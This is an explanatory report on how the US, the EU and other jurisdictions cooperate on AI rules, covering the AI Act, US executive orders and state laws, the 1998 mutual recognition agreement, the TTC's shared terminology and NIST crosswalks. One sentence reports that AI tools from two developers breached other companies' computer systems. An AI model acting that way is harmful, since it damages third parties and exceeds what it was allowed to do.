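# International Cooperation on AI Safety Between the US, the EU and Other Major Jurisdictions

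## The forms of cooperation and the two regulatory systems

Governments with different rules for artificial intelligence (AI) cooperate on AI safety through agreements, most of which are not legally binding. Under these agreements, they adopt common terminology, test models together and make their requirements for companies more similar. The United States and the European Union (EU) have signed many of these agreements with each other, and both have signed others with countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan.

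The agreements respond to the difficulty of having the same AI system checked separately in several jurisdictions. Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans in both the US and the EU. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence itself and decides whether the software may go on sale. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body checks it against the EU's device rules, and from August 2028 the EU's general AI law will also apply. Each side wants its own file, and neither has to accept the other's conclusion. If the software runs on another developer's general-purpose model, that developer also deals with a European office that can demand documents and with American and British test centres that ask for access before release.

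Companies do not know which AI laws and standards to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). The paper points to datasets of more than 200 US state and federal AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, attributes the burden that companies often blame on the EU's AI law to the combined effect of data protection law, sectoral rules and national policies. If that is right, an agreement confined to AI rules would leave much of the burden in place.

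### Forms of cooperation, from declarations to treaties

Faveri and colleagues use "regulatory interoperability" to mean intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for instance when several countries write the same standard into their laws. Some of the instruments governments use to pursue it are much more binding than others.

A joint declaration is a public statement of shared aims. It gives officials a mandate to open talks or set up working groups. Companies can use it to anticipate how the rules may change, but it does not exempt them from any required tests.

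A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of how two bodies intend to work together, normally without legal force. It sets out who contacts whom, which staff take part in joint tests and how each side handles the other's confidential material. A regulator or test centre can then exchange drafts and results that it would otherwise keep to itself, as far as its secrecy laws allow. Companies benefit indirectly if two authorities in regular contact start to ask them similar questions.

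Common principles describe good practice in a few pages. Regulators can build them into guidance, and a company can plan its development work around them before it knows the detailed requirements in either market. Their weakness is that they are general, so two regulators can both endorse "representative data" and still disagree on whether a particular set of scans is representative.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework or standard to those of another. A compliance team can use it to see which clauses of the second framework are also addressed by a document written for the first, and which have no counterpart. This saves paperwork, but a match does not oblige any authority to accept the document as sufficient.

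Shared technical standards specify how to manage risk, document software or measure performance. They let a company design and test to one standard for several markets. Standards are voluntary, but a law can attach consequences to them. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the law. The FDA keeps its own list of recognised standards, and a device maker can declare conformity to them in its application. The same international standard can therefore have legal effect in one market but not the other.

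Regulatory reliance means that one regulator uses another's assessment but makes the final decision itself. For example, it may read a foreign inspection report and decide not to send its own inspectors. The company being assessed may get a quicker answer, though it has no right to one.

A mutual recognition agreement removes that discretion within a defined field. Each side commits to accepting specified inspections, tests or certificates from the other, as the US and the EU did for several kinds of product in 1998. A manufacturer can have each inspection or test done once, and a regulator can send its inspectors elsewhere. In the classic arrangement, a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's requirements, so accepting the certificate does not mean accepting the exporting country's rules.

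Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it and can oblige them to change their own legislation. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which the US, the EU and the UK signed in September 2024, is such a treaty. Its duties fall on states, so it has little effect on companies until a state writes those duties into domestic law. An exporter may well benefit more from a narrow mutual recognition agreement.

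### The European Union: a general law

The EU regulates AI through Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. It bans a few practices, imposes extensive requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Act has global reach and covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors that bring AI to the EU market, so an American company that sells AI there has to comply.

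A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve a purpose listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU law already regulates and that needs an outside check before sale. Most AI medical devices are high-risk for the second reason.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets EU requirements. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the listed purposes, but a notified body does it for most AI medical devices. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU state has designated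 for the task and that the manufacturer pays. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Harmonised standards matter so much because a provider without them has to argue from the general wording of the law that its product complies.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

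A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. Developers must document these models, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission supervises the developers directly, without notified bodies.

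### The United States: sector agencies, voluntary frameworks and states

The US has no counterpart to the AI Act, because it has no federal statute for AI as such, but some federal law does apply to AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI deepfakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them at the victim's request. Existing sector law also covers AI in regulated products, which is why the FDA reviews stroke software. Faveri and colleagues' claim that no federal laws or regulations apply to systems such as large language models is therefore too sweeping. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it in September 2026.

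US federal policy towards frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, June 2026), President Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen,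 *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). A month later the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), which would make it hard for other governments to align with the tests.

The heads of the largest American AI companies added a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in late September, promising internal controls and outside audits. The president called the text "morally binding", but it mentions no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

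Binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to a state office, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to the German Marshall Fund, New York's RAISE Act is almost identical. Other state and local laws cover particular uses of AI. New York City, for example, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. In December 2025 Trump issued an order against state laws that conflict with federal AI policy, with an exemption for child safety, and set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Many legal experts expect the order itself to be challenged in court, because the Constitution gives only Congress the power to override state regulation. Some observers think the order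 may discourage states from passing new AI laws whatever the courts decide.

### Who does what

Six bodies recur in the agreements. Their powers over a company differ more than their names suggest.

| Body | Work on AI | What it can require of a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office of the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and helps national authorities apply the rest of it | Documents, access to a model and corrective measures; the Commission can impose fines |
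| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Evaluates medicines for the EU market, including evidence produced with the help of AI | Data to support an application; the Commission grants the authorisation |
| FDA | Reviews both medicines and medical devices for the US market | Evidence before sale, and inspections; it can refuse approval |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops measurement methods, voluntary frameworks and standards | Nothing |
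| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Tests frontier models for national security risks and assesses foreign models | Only what a developer has agreed to |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests frontier models and does research for the British government | Only what a developer has agreed to |

The FDA and the EMA are natural partners on medicines but not on devices, because the EMA does not approve devices. In the EU, notified bodies certify them and national authorities oversee the market. An understanding between the two agencies on AI in drug development therefore does not help makers of devices such as stroke software.

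The AI Office and CAISI are also unevenly matched, since the AI Office enforces a law while CAISI depends on agreements with developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it first made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's mandate also changes with the president. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists executive orders among the drivers of the institute's AI work, alongside mandates from Congress and the needs of industry.

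CAISI is an unusual partner for Europeans because it compares test methods with other governments but is also supposed to resist their rules. According to NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses its latest name, one of its duties is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

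### Two meanings of AI safety

The agreements use "AI safety" to mean two things. One is the safety of a product in use, such as whether the stroke software misses strokes or does worse on scans from an older machine. The evidence is error rates for a defined task in a defined group of patients. If the rates are too high, the maker can correct or withdraw the product.

The other is the severe risk that frontier models may pose, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Evaluators try to find out the most dangerous thing a model can do, since there is no single task or patient group to test it on. One approach is to measure "uplift", roughly how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A model may pose one kind of risk without the other.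 It may give no help with weapons but still misread a scan, or it may run accurate stroke software but be dangerous when someone else uses it.

EU law covers both product safety, mainly through the duties on high-risk systems, and severe risk, through the chapter on general-purpose models. The agencies are more specialised. The FDA and the EMA work on products and the evidence behind them, while CAISI and UK AISI concentrate on frontier models.

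The term "AI safety" has become a political liability in Washington. According to the German Marshall Fund, NIST told partner scientists in March 2025 to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. UK AISI had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to propose work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead, because American officials remain interested in those subjects. This is sensible advice, and following it would also make both sides specify which risk they mean.

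### Words, methods and legal acceptance

Two governments can agree on what a term means, how to test for it, or what legal effect the test result has, but agreement on one does not lead to agreement on the others.

Agreement on terminology is the easiest form of cooperation to reach, but a government can undo it quickly. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The State Department had already told American diplomats to make the change in their documents and positions, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. The order kept the existing statutory definition of AI for the new term but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call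 AI ‘super intelligence’*. American and European negotiators may now have to argue over the technology's name even where their legal definitions are compatible.

Agreement on methods means that two bodies would run the same test in the same way and interpret the result alike. For the stroke software, they could agree on how to choose the scans and count the misses. For frontier models, CAISI and UK AISI have run joint exercises, and the Network, a group of ten government evaluation bodies, has published key practices for measurement. Giambertoni counts evaluation, testing and compatible standards as one of only two areas of transatlantic cooperation likely to serve US strategic interests in all four of the study's AI futures. This finding suggests why Washington might continue to cooperate, but it does not show that European regulators would accept the test results.

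Legal acceptance means that an authority must, or at least may, treat work done under the other system as meeting its own requirements. It is the only form of cooperation that lets a company skip a test or an inspection. It is conceivable for medicines and devices because each side requires a decision before sale that the other could accept. The US federal government issues no licence or certificate for frontier models, and a voluntary CAISI test produces a report that the AI Office may find useful, but not an approval it could recognise. The closest US legal equivalents to the EU's duties on frontier model developers are the laws of California and New York, and a memorandum with a federal agency does not change what either state requires.

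## 1998 to 2019: mutual recognition in medicines and devices

The US and the EU began trying to accept each other's product checks in the 1990s. Their 1998 mutual recognition agreement covered medical devices and drug factories. The part on devices was never put into practice. The part on drug factories also stalled, but the two sides rewrote it in 2017, and it now spares regulators and manufacturers some repeat inspections.

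### The 1998 agreement

Negotiators for the United States and the European Community, which later became part of the EU, concluded the agreement on 20 June 1997, according to the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official gazette. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) contains general rules and six annexes. Four annexes cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety and recreational boats. The other two cover medical devices and good manufacturing practice, the rules on how a factory makes, tests and stores medicines.

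The general rules left each side's product law unchanged and ruled out mutual acceptance of standards unless an annex provided otherwise. Regulators could still ban or recall a product, as long as they gave the other side their reasons within 15 days. Either side could leave the whole agreement, or a single annex, with six months' notice.

The annexes on health products committed regulators to less than the other annexes did. For telecommunications equipment, regulators would accept the other side's results "without any further conformity assessment of the products" after a two-year transition. For devices and drug factories, the transition lasted three years and had to end in a finding that the other side's assessors were equivalent. Even then, the importing regulator would only "normally" endorse their reports. If a report was inconsistent, or defects had appeared in products on the market,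 the regulator could ask for clarification and, if doubts remained, carry out its own check.

### The device annex

Under the device annex, a European maker of ultrasound scanners could have hired a European assessment body to review its scanner against US requirements. The body would then have sent its report to the FDA for 510(k) clearance, the route for devices similar to one already on sale. In the other direction, an American body would have examined a device against European requirements and reported to a notified body of the manufacturer's choice.

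Reports on manufacturers' quality systems could cover any medical device that both sides regulated. Reports on products could cover only a list of lower-risk and medium-risk devices, including examination gloves, hearing aids, CT scanners and infusion pumps. The list excluded devices in the highest-risk class unless both sides agreed to add one.

The plan for the transition included seminars, joint training and observed inspections. In the last six months, the two sides would judge each assessment body by whether it had submitted enough adequate reports, and only those that passed could take part in the working phase.

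The annex seems to have stalled at this stage. *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile*, in the trade publication Clinica, reported that the formal listing of the bodies was still incomplete when the agreement had been expected to be in full operation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) still contained the transition-period provisions more than 20 years after the signing, but this is weaker evidence because obsolete rules often go unrepealed.

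The reasons for the failure are poorly documented, but the terms of the annex suggest two. First, the FDA would have had to accept product reviews from outside organisations while it was still running a pilot programme to test whether outside review worked within the US. The annex made wider coverage depend on the success of that pilot. Second, the two sides had to approve assessment bodies one by one, based on their reports. Manufacturers had little reason to hire a body whose reports the FDA might not accept, so new bodies may have struggled to build a record.

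### The drug-factory annex and its revival

The drug-factory annex had a simpler task because public inspectorates on both sides already inspected factories for much the same things. The two systems were equivalent if they were "sufficiently comparable" for each side to judge from the other's inspection reports whether a factory met the rules. Their procedures did not have to be identical. The criteria included legal powers, protection against conflicts of interest, staff training, how inspections were conducted, enforcement and recall monitoring.

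Even so, the FDA later acknowledged that this annex was "never fully implemented", in a statement published in American Pharmaceutical Review as *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*. Congress revived the idea in 2012 with the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which let the FDA make agreements to recognise a foreign authority's drug inspections if it found that authority capable of inspecting to US requirements.

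From May 2014, the FDA and the EU each examined how the other inspected manufacturers, according to FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. FDA staff observed as inspectors from some EU member states audited the inspectorate of another. The work took a long time because the EU has no single drug inspectorate, so the FDA had to reach a separate conclusion on each country.

On 1 March 2017, the committee that oversees the 1998 agreement replaced the old annex through *Decision No 1/2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017). In June, the European Commission confirmed that the FDA could inspect at a level equivalent to the EU's, and from 1 November European authorities could rely on the FDA's inspection results, according to EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*.

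On the same day, the FDA recognized the inspectorates of the first eight EU countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to the trade article *MRA: FDA now recognizes EU Inspectorates in 8 of 28 countries*. It added the others as it finished assessing them. Slovakia was the last, on 11 July 2019, after five years of assessments, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

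After these findings, the regulators could exchange reports. The FDA uses a partner's recent inspection report to decide whether a factory is suitable to supply the US market, instead of sending its own team. It can still inspect, and has said it will continue to in some cases, such as when it needs to assess how a company makes a product before approving it. It expected to save mainly on routine surveillance, the periodic visits to factories that already supply the market.

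Importers also no longer have to retest in the EU batches of medicine made and tested in the US, according to *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019), by the Finnish medicines agency Fimea. A "qualified person", the expert whom EU law makes responsible for releasing medicines, still has to certify each batch.

In July 2019, the arrangement covered certain human medicines and the inspections that each side made in its own territory, according to the Belgian regulator FAMHP's *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*. A factory in India that supplied both markets could therefore still expect inspections by both sides. One aim of the agreement was to free inspectors to visit such factories.

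### How many inspections it saved

Soon after the last member state joined, the FDA reported that it had deferred 157 inspections in the EU since November 2017 after reviewing information from its partners. EU authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that studied such agreements worldwide at the FDA's request had recommended collecting this kind of data.

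According to *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*, the FDA reported that relying on partners' reports let it cut routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019. This is a substantial reduction, given that 2019 was the first year in which all member states took part, and they all did so for only half of it. Some of these inspections may have been postponed rather than cancelled, and the figure doesn't show how much time or money manufacturers saved.

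GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that after the pandemic the FDA was still using trusted foreign regulators' reports in place of its own inspections, while it was generally losing investigators faster than it could hire them. FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* lists agreements in force with the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and notes that the EU agreement was expanded in May 2023.

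### Similar decisions on new drugs

Inspecting factories is a small part of a drug regulator's work. The larger task is deciding whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, and the FDA and the EMA usually reach the same decision.

In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020), Kashoki and colleagues, officials from the two agencies, compared the outcomes of 107 applications for new medicines. According to a legal summary that Paquet co-wrote, the EMA and FDA's initial decisions on approval matched in 91% of cases, and in 98% once companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination.

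In the end, the EMA and the FDA still disagreed on two drugs. Europe approved the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, but the US did not, as Brennan (2019) reported in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*.

According to the EMA, the agencies most often reached different decisions because they drew different conclusions about efficacy. The next most common reason was that they had received different clinical data. Companies tended to apply to the FDA first, so the EMA often saw additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. In those cases, the EMA was more likely than the FDA to grant a standard approval or approve a broader use. When the FDA approved a drug on a second attempt, it was mostly because the company had sent it the extra data the EMA had already seen. Some of these disagreements might therefore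 disappear if companies sent both agencies the same data at the same time.

Disagreements over the same evidence are harder to remove. Brennan describes a later case, outside the study, involving the sickle cell drug Endari. The FDA approved it based on a trial in which patients taking the drug averaged fewer hospital visits for sickle cell crises than patients on placebo. The EMA's committee concluded that the main study had not shown such an effect.

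The 91% figure is also a little less impressive than it looks, because regulators approve most applications that reach a decision. Two agencies that each approved nine applications in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. The sample covered only a short period, left out important categories of biological medicines and contained many cancer drugs. However, Kadam and a colleague at the FDA later reported a similar rate of agreement, 95%, on generic drugs that the same company had submitted to both agencies between 2017 and 2020.

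Two regulators can approve the same drug but analyse the evidence differently. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a study of fast-tracked cancer drugs, examined 28 EMA approvals that followed an FDA approval. In 19 of them, the EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. A company that had prepared its case for one agency would still have faced different questions from the other.

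None of this is legal recognition. The two agencies evaluate applications independently, and the EMA describes their joint working groups as places to share information, not to make decisions. A company with an FDA approval still has to file a full application in Europe, pay for it and wait. Neither agency could safely rely on a 98% match to stop reviewing, since it cannot know in advance which drugs fall into the other 2%. The match also results from two separate reviews, and it might not last if one of them ended.

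### Conditions for recognition

Recognition worked for drug factories because several conditions held at once. They provide a test for the later agreements on AI:

- Both sides need the same piece of work. An inspection report answers a factual question that the FDA and European inspectorates both ask, namely whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice. A decision to approve a drug also involves a judgement about how much benefit justifies how much risk, and the 1998 agreement left that to each side.
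- The law lets the receiving authority use the other's work. The FDA needed an act of Congress before the second attempt could go ahead. A memorandum between agencies cannot supply that power.
- Each side has tested the competence of the particular body whose work it will accept. The FDA could finish this task for 28 countries' public inspectorates, but the device annex stalled over its list of assessment bodies. The result does not pass automatically to anyone else, since under the 1998 agreement a deal with a third country places no obligation on the other party.
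- The authorities can see the evidence behind a conclusion. A bare certificate would not let the FDA judge whether an inspector had looked at the right production line. Full reports contain trade secrets, so the exchange also depends on rules about confidentiality.
- The receiving authority can refuse. Under the original drug-factory annex, an inspectorate whose competence one side contested lost its status if the two sides could not agree within 30 days. This makes recognition less certain for companies, but regulators who remain answerable for unsafe medicines at home would be unlikely to accept it on other terms.

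## 2021 to 2023: the Trade and Technology Council and a shared vocabulary

In 2021, two years after the FDA finished assessing Europe's drug inspectorates, the US and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a much looser arrangement for newer technologies. Ministers and officials from both sides met through it until April 2024. Its main results on AI were a work plan and a list of shared definitions, neither of which obliged a regulator to accept the other side's work.

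### Why the two sides set it up

The EU proposed the TTC in December 2020, shortly after Joe Biden won the US presidential election. The two sides launched it at a summit on 15 June 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Launch of EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. They hoped to avoid new trade barriers and to develop common standards for technologies that were still young. They also wanted to counter China's growing digital power, according to Wired-Gov's *EU and US set up Trade and Technology Council* (2021).

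The abandoned attempt by the US and the EU to negotiate a comprehensive trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, influenced the TTC's design. *Legal Convergence Through Soft Law?* (Fahey, 2024) describes the TTC as a deliberate move away from that kind of regulatory cooperation and towards shared policy on global problems. *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology* (Schneider-Petsinger, 2022) points out that the TTC's founders also left contentious issues out of its scope. This made the TTC easier to start, but by late 2022 a dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law with large subsidies for clean technology, threatened to overshadow its work.

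### Working groups without legal powers

Three members of Biden's cabinet and two vice-presidents of the European Commission chaired the TTC. They first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021, and the TTC held six ministerial meetings in all. Ten working groups, each led by US agencies and Commission departments, did the detailed work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The group on technology standards handled most of the work on AI.

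At Pittsburgh, ministers opposed "social scoring", in which a government rates people by their behaviour. They agreed to discuss how to measure the accuracy of AI systems and reduce bias, and planned a joint study of AI's effects on jobs. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) also stated that the cooperation was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side. The Commission had proposed the AI Act five months earlier, and the working groups had no power to change its requirements.

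Neither side had given the TTC the legal basis to do more. Fahey explains that the EU makes binding international agreements under Article 218 of one of its founding treaties, and that the TTC operated outside that procedure. The Commission sent the joint statement and AI roadmap of December 2022 to the member states under a separate procedure for non-binding instruments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). In the US, Congress had no formal role in approving the results, so officials could promise to coordinate but could not change a statute or commit the next president. When the two sides wanted a binding deal on critical minerals, the EU opened separate negotiations under Article 218.

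### The Joint Roadmap of December 2022

Ministers on the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council adopted the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) at their third meeting, held near Washington. The roadmap set out three lines of work and assigned an expert group to each.

The first was terminology. Experts would compare how American, European and international documents used words such as "risk", "robustness" and "bias", and then develop shared definitions.

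The second was standards and measurement tools. The two sides would look for international standards of interest to both, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management, and encourage their experts to help write them. They also planned a public online collection of metrics and methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy. Officials told companies and civil society groups that the TTC itself would not write standards, according to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023).

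The third line of work was monitoring risks. Experts would keep a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based partly on incident reports, and develop tests that both sides could use. The roadmap warned that accuracy alone does not show whether a system is fit for use, because the harm from an error depends on the setting. For the stroke software, a 5% miss rate might be tolerable where a radiologist reads every scan, but dangerous where doctors look only at the scans it flags.

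The roadmap divided these tasks into short-term and long-term objectives but gave no dates. It also acknowledged that the two sides might disagree on questions that largely determine what a company has to do: who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how much to leave to voluntary measures.

The first line of work produced two published editions of a joint list of terms. The other two are harder to trace. Fahey's table of the TTC's legally significant outcomes includes the roadmap and the list of terms, but neither the collection of metrics nor the risk tracker. A technical database might not belong in such a table, so their omission does not prove that the work stopped.

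### What the joint definitions settled

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* appeared in May 2023 with 65 terms. Most entries gave a definition from a European source, one from an American source and an agreed version. The experts said they were not aiming for complete harmonisation, since the two legal systems might need different definitions.

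The entry on "safety" shows how the experts chose between definitions. The European column described accidents caused by badly designed machine learning systems. The American column used an international standard, under which AI systems should not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The experts adopted the American version. It suits a medical device with a stated use better than a frontier model, which people may use for purposes that nobody defined.

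The first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023, defined bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes, for instance by giving privileged groups an advantage. A separate entry for "harmful bias" dealt mainly with people's conscious and unconscious attitudes, and the two definitions overlapped. The second edition, published in April 2024, separated them clearly. It defined bias as an AI system's "differential treatment of different groups" and harmful bias as biases with negative effects, such as unfair or discriminatory outcomes.

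If the stroke software misses more strokes in women than in men, that is bias under the 2024 definitions, and it is harmful if women receive worse care as a result. Using a different threshold for older patients because their scans look different would also be bias, but it might well improve their care. The two sides thus agreed that unequal treatment is not always a fault, and that harmful bias can come from human decisions, technical limits or unexpected uses as well as from training data.

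The US and the EU had not agreed which groups a developer must compare, which error rates matter, how large a gap is unfair or who has to correct it. An FDA reviewer and an EU notified body could therefore apply the joint definition to the same software and reach opposite conclusions.

Some Europeans worried about the definitions. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that a narrow definition of bias might leave out some types of discrimination that the EU addresses, and argued that elected legislators should define such concepts. The experts did avoid defining terms that legislators were still debating, and listed 41 of them as "pending" in an annex. These included "risk", "harm", "provider" and "artificial intelligence", but not "bias".

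The 2024 edition added 13 terms, four of them on subjects from the pending list: AI system, training data, deep fake and the life cycle of an AI system. It took its definition of a deep fake from the AI Act and derived its definition of training data from the Act, so on these two terms the joint list followed EU law instead of helping to shape it.

The shared vocabulary still lacked an entry for "risk", although the AI Act's final text defined it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, uses a broader concept that also covers positive consequences. A company could therefore record possible benefits as risks under the NIST framework that would not count as risks under the AI Act.

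The experts asked for comments on the first edition and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the experts took as a sign of emerging consensus, but with so few contributions, the lack of comments may only mean that people had little interest in those terms. At least one official document uses the joint definitions. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites the definition of "accountability" in its *Glossary of Terms*.

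### Research for the public good

On 27 January 2023, the US government and the European Commission signed a separate administrative arrangement on AI for the public good. It covered research on extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, electricity grids, and agriculture. It was not legally binding and did not concern product approval.

The two sides aimed to build models jointly while each kept its own data at home. This matters most in health, where privacy law makes it difficult to send patient records across the Atlantic. A month earlier, they had planned to assess privacy-enhancing technologies and synthetic data (artificial data, often made to resemble real records) for health and medicine, according to IAPP's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council settle on AI roadmap*.

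The joint work has produced few visible results. In April 2024, ministers reported that joint teams had set milestones for extreme weather, energy and emergency response, but they reported only progress on health and agriculture. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) covered the launch of a research alliance at the same time. The milestones and the alliance are still plans, and no jointly built medical model seems to have come into use.

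### How a crosswalk works

NIST has published several crosswalks for its framework. These compare requirements in the same way that the joint list compares words. The framework consists of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose the maker of the stroke software has found that the software misses more strokes on scans from older machines. Its compliance team has written a plan for dealing with this risk, in line with an outcome called Manage 1.3. The team now wants to know whether it can also use the plan for the AI Act or for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

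| Document | Provision | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Manage 1.3 | Develop, plan and document responses to high-priority risks; options include reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clause 6.1.3, on treating AI risks | Choose how to treat each risk, select controls, write a treatment plan and have management approve it and accept the remaining risk |
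| AI Act | Article 9, on risk management for high-risk systems | Eliminate or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design as far as technically feasible, and make sure the remaining risk is acceptable |

All three provisions require a company to identify a risk, decide what to do about it and record the decision. The team can reuse its description of the problem, its test results and much of its plan.

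The three documents diverge when the company decides what to do about the risk. Under NIST's framework, it may accept the risk or transfer it, for example by buying insurance. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide largely by its own criteria. Under the AI Act, insurance would not be enough, because it does not help a patient whose stroke the software missed. The company would have to improve the software if it could, add safeguards for what it could not fix, and warn hospitals about the older machines.

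Even a perfect match would not give the company a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards provide one, and only for the requirements they cover. A crosswalk is not a standard, and NIST's framework is "not a compliance mechanism", according to the roadmap's appendix.

An international standard does not qualify automatically either, even after Europe adopts it. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) word for word as a European standard, but it carries no presumption of conformity unless it is cited in the Official Journal. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is also limited, because it covers how a company manages AI, whereas a notified body has to assess a particular product. The harmonised standards for the AI Act are being developed separately, and progress is slow.

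### The OECD definition and the G7 code

Washington and Brussels also adopted two texts that they had negotiated with other countries. The first is the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The November 2023 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

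The EU relies on the word "infers" to distinguish AI from software that only carries out rules written by people. The stroke software counts as AI because it infers from a scan whether to raise an alert, while a program that sorts scans by date does not.

The AI Act uses nearly the same wording, and the TTC's experts copied the OECD text into their second edition. US federal law is closer to the OECD's 2019 version. It refers to "human-defined objectives" and to predictions, recommendations and decisions, but doesn't mention content. This makes no difference for the stroke software, but a lawyer might have more to argue about with a system that writes text, or one that pursues goals nobody set explicitly.

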